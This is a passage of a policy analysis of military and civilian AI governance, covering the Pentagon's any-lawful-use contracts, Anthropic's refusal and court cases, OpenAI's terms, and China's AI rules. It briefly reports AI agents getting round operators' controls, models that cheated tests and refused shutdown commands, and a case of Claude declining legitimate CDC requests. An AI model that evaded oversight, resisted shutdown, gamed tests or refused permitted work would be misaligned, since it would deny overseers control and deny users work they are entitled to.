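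The effect of a developer's refusal depends largely on how many good suppliers there are. If one developer's model were far ahead, its refusal could deny the armed forces something they couldn't buy elsewhere. The same would happen if every developer adopted the same limit. As agencies bring in more vendors, which Memorandum 11 orders them to do, the government has less reason to punish one that refuses.

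Elected control also depends on information. Voters cannot judge a surveillance programme they have never heard of. Congress can find out more, but Trump made that harder on 20 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to withhold communications from Congress when officials decide that executive privilege protects them. An AI vendor that knew of a fault in a military system might therefore have to consult the administration before telling Congress what it had told the Pentagon.

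Congress is also elected, and Nguyen thinks it should set the limits, rather than the executive alone, and should write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz supports the principle of a human chain of command but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it, given its view of executive power. These objections weaken the claim that the administration's own reading of "lawful" should be final, but not the case against a company veto.

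### Limits based on reliability and limits based on rights

The case for company limits starts from developers' knowledge of how their models fail, including in training and in tests that no customer sees. A developer may know, for example, that its model invents details when its instructions conflict. The Pentagon knows the terrain, the enemy and the rules of engagement, which the developer does not, so neither can judge alone whether a model is fit for use in a weapon. This is a good reason to make developers disclose their test results, and to hold a model back until someone has tested it for the job. It does not justify a permanent veto for the developer, since good enough results would remove the objection.

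A different argument is that the law lags behind what AI can do. American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records by hand, their number limited how many people an agency could follow. A model that can read all the records removes that limit, while the law stays the same. Memorandum 11 forbids only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, whereas Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans even if a court would allow it. In practice, the two limits therefore differ on surveillance that is legal because nobody has yet written a law against it.

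The government can answer that Congress, not a vendor, should update the law. But a company that declines a sale does not change the law for anyone else. Businesses often turn down lawful work, and the buyer can look elsewhere. A firm would be equally free to refuse because it disliked the president, however, so a company's right to set a limit does not show that the limit is wise.

Limits on security AI differ in whether a perfect model would remove the reason for them. The 2024 Framework banned agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw it. That limit concerns reliability, and a better model could satisfy it. The Framework also banned profiling people solely because they had exercised a right such as free speech. A more accurate model would make that profiling more harmful. The nuclear rule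 doesn't fit either case well, because people may want a human to answer for a nuclear launch however well the machine performs.

Anthropic's ban on domestic mass surveillance is also about rights. Its ban on lethal autonomous weapons is about reliability if the worry is that today's models misidentify targets, but not if the objection is that no machine should decide to kill. Testing against an agreed failure rate could settle a dispute about reliability, and the developer's evidence would deserve special weight. An AI company has no special expertise in how closely a state may watch its citizens, and testing cannot resolve that question. The company can refuse to take part in surveillance, but only legislatures and courts can set limits for everyone.

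### Whether defence demand makes civilian AI safer

Supporters of defence work can also argue that armies are demanding customers, so supplying them should make AI safer for everyone. Nguyen comes close to this argument when he predicts that what governments and businesses require and buy over the next three years will determine which firms operate at scale. Civilians would benefit only if the Pentagon insisted on good evidence and companies applied the resulting methods to civilian products.

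The Pentagon does not always insist that its AI projects follow its 2021 principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reported. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

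Independent testing has also lost staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the office that oversees operational tests of new weapons, and that GAO found this limits how deeply and widely the office can check them. Some of the remaining staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise. In April GAO reported that Pentagon policy did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing terms worked in a contract. If staff don't collect these lessons, the Pentagon is poorly placed to raise standards across the AI industry.

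Some of the Pentagon's requirements would nevertheless suit civilian users. Its new software rules, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, took effect on 8 September. They treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must record which models they used so they can trace faults later. Approved AI services must allow audits and guarantee that government data will not train outside models. Businesses were already asking AI vendors for similar promises about their own data. A bank or hospital could use all of these checks, but most of them bind the Pentagon's programmers and leave the model itself unchanged.

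The security help in Memorandum 11 could reach civilians more directly. Defence and intelligence agencies are to partner with willing companies. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and security research that companies cannot do alone. One aim is to stop distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of a better one. If the partnerships keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, everyone benefits, but they do not address the risk of a model misleading its own users.

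Secret tests can help the public too, if developers act on the results. Under a separate executive order from June, developers may give officials access to models with advanced hacking skills up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The agencies' evaluation methods are classified, but a developer that learned of a dangerous ability could add a filter before release and protect every customer. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the scheme. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not confirm that the scheme was fully running or that any company had shared an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The White House had excluded open-weight models from the scheme, although testing before release matters most for them.

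Memorandum 25 linked secret tests to civilian safety more firmly than Memorandum 11 does. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main government contact for developers. Agencies had to share the results of their own AI safety tests with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to write standard test methods, with publication only "where appropriate" and after a White House review. Tests that draw on nuclear weapons data or reveal how an enemy could fool a targeting system, for example, would stay secret under any president.

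Other advice is public, including ten voluntary practices that the NSA (2026) published in October with NIST and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They are for developers whose AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government. The advice would suit incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. A defence agency is therefore offering civilian developers useful help, but publication alone does not show whether they have used it.

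The best evidence of government methods passing into commercial practice comes from ordinary computer security. Federal purchasing rules require contractors to follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, and NIST's publications have shaped what regulators expect for more than a decade, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. NIST's new draft on protecting AI data centres could have a similar effect. But NIST is a civilian agency and federal purchasing extends well beyond defence, so this is weak evidence of the military's influence. These controls are also meant to keep intruders out of computers, and there is no comparable record for tests of how a model behaves. For red-teaming, the Pentagon borrowed methods from the companies.

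The test methods that Memorandum 11 orders could begin to change this. They were due on 3 October 2026, along with the company partnerships, a joint strategy for managing AI risks and faster buying procedures. The policy for AI in national security systems, a computing plan, a classified annex and the update to Directive 3000.09 were due on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of the updated directive or the test methods, and no public confirmation that agencies had met any of the other deadlines, though some of the work may be secret. The NSA's talks with developers and the October advice are progress in the same field, but both came mainly from other White House initiatives.

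## Beijing's case for state control at home and United Nations rules abroad

American arguments about AI safety rules are mostly about how much the rules would slow AI development. The Chinese government denies that it has to choose between safety and speed. Its officials say that AI can keep growing only if it is secure, so the state should direct both the growth and the controls. They also want countries to make global rules through the United Nations (UN) rather than in a group led by the United States.

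Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group that the internet regulator supervises, went further and said that strong security "safeguards innovation", the Indian business newspaper Mint reported. This is partly a familiar argument for regulation, since companies invest more readily when they know what the government will forbid. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for the reliability of a chatbot as well as the stability of Communist Party rule. Chinese AI safety rules therefore include censorship as well as testing.

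The state also promotes AI development. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes its role with an official slogan, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans power plants, data centres and university places, and guarantees Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand, while companies compete to build models. Beijing wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets give officials a reason not to overburden companies with rules.

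### What the civilian rules require

China wrote its main binding rules one technology at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces most of them.

| In force from | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees | File the algorithm with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
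| January 2023 | Synthetic media, such as artificial voices and faces | Label content that could mislead; tell users to get consent from people whose face or voice they edit |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Use lawful training data; protect personal information; prevent banned content |
| September 2025 | AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Add a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's hidden data |

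A company must file with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most popular chatbots. It reports the algorithm's type and purpose and submits its own risk assessment. If the service is generative, the company must also carry out a security assessment.

A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, sets out the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, including ones about China's political system and history, so that companies cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

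These are the kind of numerical limits that Trump's Memorandum 11 lacks, but they apply to what a model says rather than what it can do. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Most of the others are discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The list does not include escape from human control or help with making a biological weapon.

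Officials have since begun to address those dangers, mainly through guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no test for any model. In May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) says the policy departs from earlier regulation, which focused on filing, content and data. The trade publication Forkast reported that users must keep the final decision over what an agent does and that the CAC named "loss of behavioral control" as a risk.

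The fullest treatment is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee released on 14 September under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the previous version already showed growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 3.0 discusses models that cheated in tests and refused commands to shut down, according to a Korean column (OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*). The framework advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it goes out of use. It also covers threats to the state's ideology.

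The framework's recommendations bind companies only if regulators turn them into standards and rules. For now, China has binding tests for political content but mostly advice on dangerous capabilities. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly said in DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, that Beijing imposes only modest requirements on the general models that other products build on. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expected more testing of capabilities before release.

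None of the civilian rules in the table governs the PLA's own systems. The 2023 generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover an army unit running a model on its own network, even though they contain no national security exemption that names the military. A public chatbot that the army later adopted would have gone through the civilian tests, but those tests are almost no use in judging whether it can identify a target.

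### Whether regulation has held Chinese firms back

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that China's record contradicts the belief that tougher regulation means losing the AI race. In June 2026 he wrote that well-designed rules can reduce harm while leaving companies free to compete. Mint cited his argument alongside Stanford University's count of notable models for 2025, which listed 35 from Chinese institutions and 59 from American ones. Stanford also found that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, put Chinese models months rather than years behind the leading American ones.

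This is better evidence than the British finance and American drug reviews that Abiri relied on, because it concerns AI companies under binding rules that compete with rivals under lighter ones. It shows that China's rules did not stop its industry from nearly catching up, but Chinese firms might have caught up sooner without them. Sheehan acknowledges that testing delayed some early models and drove some companies out of generative AI. State support and a large pool of researchers may have made up for the delays.

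The rules that Chinese companies survived are also milder than Beijing's first draft, and they mostly require a company to filter answers and document its data. A rule that stopped companies from releasing a model until they could rule out dangerous behaviour might delay them much more, and China has not yet tried one. Sheehan's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that any binding AI law is ruinous, but it is less relevant to the strict safety limits that worry American developers most.

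### The plan for global rules

Beijing's proposals abroad began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023. China followed it in 2024 with a plan to train people and build AI capacity in poorer countries and a UN General Assembly resolution on the same subject, and in 2025 with a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) called for AI that is "always under human control" and for a global framework based on consensus. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American trade controls.

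Beijing reasons that nearly every country belongs to the UN, so rules made there would have the consent of the countries that must follow them. A November 2025 white paper on arms control, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rejects using rules written by "certain country blocs" as a substitute for universal ones or as an excuse for sanctions. In a July 2026 position paper, China told a UN cybersecurity body that every country should be free to choose its AI technology without taking sides, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). The position paper also proposed a global system for testing how much large AI models threaten cybersecurity. This is one of China's most practical ideas because it could produce results that other governments can check.

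China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops safely and fairly. It had not settled its leadership by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so it is too early to judge what rules it might make.

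WAICO fits awkwardly with Beijing's case for UN rules because it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). When Beijing proposed it in 2025, officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the main channel (Pandaily, *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, 2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His presence makes it harder to call WAICO a rival to the UN. But if its members agreed on technical standards among themselves and then brought them to the UN as a bloc, they would be doing much of what China accuses America's allies of doing.

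### Military AI and Dong Jun's speech

China applies the same ideas to military AI. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* asks countries to seek consensus through dialogue and build an effective system of governance. Chinese diplomats now speak of "human-centered" military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the Chinese delegation said that armies should obey international humanitarian law, keep weapons under human control and stop pursuing absolute military advantage, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

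Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, said in May that China opposes lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. He said it supports a legally binding agreement "when conditions are mature", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. That condition leaves Beijing free to decide when the time is right for an agreement.

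Defence Minister Dong Jun made the broadest version of the argument on 16 September, when he opened the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's main defence conference. Delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions attended, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Dong said governments should respond to worries such as military misuse of AI by holding security talks, assessing risks, sharing experience and writing rules, The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reported. He wanted the UN at the centre of the international system and a stronger voice for developing countries. Without naming the United States, he condemned "hegemonism" and the forming of cliques, according to ABC Color's *El ministro chino de Defensa pide "prepararse antes de que llueva"* (2026).

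Sputnik's *中國防長出席2026年香山論壇* (2026) reported that Dong blamed insecurity on unequal development and called closing the gap between rich and poor countries the root cure. He said development is the greatest guarantee of security for the Global South. This reverses the argument officials make at home, that security makes development possible. Both can be true, but Dong's version suits an audience that has little AI to regulate and wants more of it. It also makes any restriction on technology sales look like a threat to the buyer's security.

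### Influence, weapons and Beijing's reply

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that this diplomacy serves Chinese influence. If other countries adopt standards like China's, Chinese companies can export their models more easily, while American companies face higher costs and awkward political choices. They add that Beijing has so far viewed model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. One of their examples is a government think tank's safety benchmark, which grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and major national policies. A government that adopted such tests as neutral technical standards could also import Chinese political judgements.

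The binding rules support Wong and Fedasiuk's point about the regime, although version 3.0 of the safety framework, published four months after their article, devotes more space to loss of control. Their point about influence is also plausible. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and Schaefer sees WAICO partly as a way to bring the Global South onto Chinese technology. But a common testing system could still be useful to other countries, even if China proposed it to gain influence. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves want Washington to join the talks and defend its own interests there.

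China's military programme raises a different doubt, because the country's calls for restraint have not slowed its own work. At least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese delegation that called for prudence at the summit in Spain also said that China would continue to "advance military intelligentization". Neither China nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, attributed China's decision partly to its need to keep room for military AI while it catches up. He explained the American refusal in a similar way, saying the United States wanted to protect its lead. This was his own analysis, not an official statement.

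Beijing does not deny building military AI. It says that every major army is doing so, that its own work follows its defence needs, and that it will keep its policy transparent and stay out of an arms race. Outsiders cannot check much of this because China publishes no military AI budget.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of acting recklessly. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. He warned against giving "algorithms the power to determine life and death", and said this could erode accountability in war and let the technology run out of control, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. American critics of the any-lawful-use clause have similar worries. Jiang's criticism would be more convincing if Beijing published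 the terms on which Chinese companies supply the PLA.

Beijing describes American controls on chips and models as an attempt to keep technological hegemony by breaking up supply chains, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). The new safety framework classes supply cuts caused by some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. Treating supply cuts this way follows from the broad meaning of *anquan*, since a hospital that cannot replace its chips may lose a system it depends on, though an American engineer would probably call the matter a trade dispute.

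China also uses trade controls for leverage. Yu describes how it uses its dominance in rare earth minerals to bargain against the American chip bans. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to DigiChina's discussion, pointed to media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models, possibly to keep know-how from leaking abroad.

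## Whether defence contracts change the safeguards on commercial models

Some of the American contract terms that China's Defence Ministry criticised in March are public, because OpenAI published some of its own and Anthropic took the Pentagon to court. Readers can use these records to check which safeguards the Pentagon wanted companies to remove, and whether people outside government got a different model as a result.

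### Company bans before 2026

Some companies had relaxed their bans on military work before the Pentagon required it. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In 2018, Google left Project Maven, which began as an effort to have software sort through drone video, and then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership and a need for democracies to lead.

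Both companies changed their written policies, and doing so did not require a different model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the Anthropic dispute to the earlier tension over Maven. One large difference is that Google left Maven voluntarily and the Pentagon did not punish it.

### The any-lawful-use order and Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gave officials until early July to add "any lawful use" clauses, which override a vendor's usage policy, to contracts for AI services. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* reports that the strategy left out the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, though it did not explicitly cancel the department's preference for human control over weapons. The strategy also bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" makes their answers less truthful. This ban concerns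 how a company trains its model, so it could affect more people than the contract clauses do.

Anthropic had faced the same demand months earlier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for military users was already looser than the public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

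Amodei explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous operations reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. He objected that a commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. That arrangement would have been more flexible than an absolute ban, but it would also have drawn the company into individual military decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy.

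After American forces captured Venezuela's President Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive what part their platform had played, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. The question offended Pentagon leaders and worsened their dispute with Anthropic. Amodei later assured them that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

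On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude endangers military systems and the second implies that the military must have it.

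Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with the company.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and relies mostly on existing laws and policies to set the limits.

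The contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the scope of the ban depends on those rules. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by choosing an area and a type of target, then letting the weapon find the targets. The contract also requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions, which the directive already required.

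On surveillance, OpenAI's first published terms required the Pentagon to follow the Constitution and several intelligence laws, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Amodei objected that an agency could legally buy commercial data about Americans and have AI analyse it. On 2 March, two days after publishing the terms, OpenAI announced an amendment. Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not deliberately track or monitor Americans, including with data it has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service.

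OpenAI said the amendment was meant to make its principles as clear as possible. The amendment came soon after a public backlash in which users pushed the Claude app above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. The timing suggests that commercial pressure helped to tighten the defence contract.

The remaining protections are technical. OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install it on a drone. OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances to work alongside the government. It also says it will not supply a version without safety training. The table applies these terms to five possible uses.

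| Possible use | Contract, as amended | Cloud-only supply | OpenAI's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone with no data link picks its own targets using a model on board | Forbids it only where law or policy requires human control | Prevents it | Not needed |
| A drone sends images to a server and attacks whatever the model selects | Forbids it only where law or policy requires human control | Does not prevent it | Might block it |
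| An analyst follows named Americans using bought location data | Forbids it | Does not prevent it | Might block it |
| An analyst studying a foreign group also picks up Americans' messages | Probably allows it if the collection is lawful | Does not prevent it | Uncertain |
| A commander asks for a ranked list of targets and decides on each one | Allows it | Does not prevent it | Would probably let it through |

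The Decoder raises the second case, which is the most serious gap. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, but a weapon with a good data link could query a model on a distant server instead. A filter might detect requests to choose targets, but it could not easily determine whether a person would check the answer before the weapon fired, because that happens after the model has replied.

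The amendment also has a gap, because it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An analyst who searches a huge collection of foreign messages may learn a lot about Americans without intending to. Anthropic was worried about this sort of case, in which Claude collects more than its user intended.

OpenAI also says its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen the limits. In the wording it published, only Directive 3000.09 has a date. The phrase about what "Department policy requires" has none, and a Pentagon lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle this. The question matters because Memorandum 11 has since ordered an update to the directive. The memorandum also requires government approval for material changes to a system in use,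 so OpenAI may be less free to update its filters than it was in February.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, responded to critics who preferred Anthropic's approach by saying that people cannot distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's contract would have held. The Decoder points out in reply that an explicit ban leaves less room for interpretation than a reference to existing law.

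But Mulligan has a point about enforcement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and could not technically enforce its policy. Monitoring software scored requests for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI therefore has a better chance of noticing a violation, despite its weaker wording, if its filters work as described. The published terms do not make clear whether OpenAI or the Pentagon would have to give way if the filters blocked something lawful.

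### What other suppliers accepted

*Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) lists the seven companies in the May agreements as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. The Pentagon said it would put their tools to "lawful operational use". To compare with OpenAI's contract text, there is no public text for the other six companies or for Oracle.

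OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as its own. It is not known whether the other companies received those terms or asked for any limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had, but he was trying to win a negotiation at the time.

The suppliers also sell different things, so the same clause would affect them differently. Amazon and Microsoft can host other companies' models on their servers, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Reflection is a start-up that develops open-weight models, so a promise like OpenAI's to run its own filters would have little effect once the Pentagon had a copy of the model on its own computers.

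Some OpenAI and Google employees did not share their companies' position and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to bring two cases. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader because it applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

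Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before use. The government largely dropped this argument and said instead that it could not trust the company.

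She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Under the legal test, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo linked the growing risk to its behaviour in the press. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a top secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic was a likely saboteur.

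Lin's last main ground was due process. Anthropic received no warning and no chance to respond before the punishment began, and she found no emergency that excused this. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that it also covered eight other agencies that had stopped using Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department.

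The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

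On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company "manipulates" a model by training it not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He was concerned that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

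The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic the reasons and letting it respond afterwards. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical reading of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court considered the matter urgent, partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

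Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national security threat.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the statutes are worded differently. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because both courts examined the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about what Hegseth was punishing.

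Katsas's reasoning about training is better than the government's original claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task even when its maker has no access to it. Lin's evidence includes a 2025 case in which Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other partners to fix the problem. But testing would reveal most such refusals before the Pentagon bought the model.

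The ruling could also apply to almost any safety-trained model, including OpenAI's. OpenAI runs filters that can interrupt its model during use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. The Pentagon still welcomed OpenAI, which suggests it cared more about the contract clause than about the technical risk of a vendor interfering.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage. That is a fair reason to choose another vendor, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

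### Where the dispute stands

The FASCSA designation remains in force. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in Pentagon work, report it and remove it. The designation does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. One of its arguments is that a law about hostile foreigners now reaches nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

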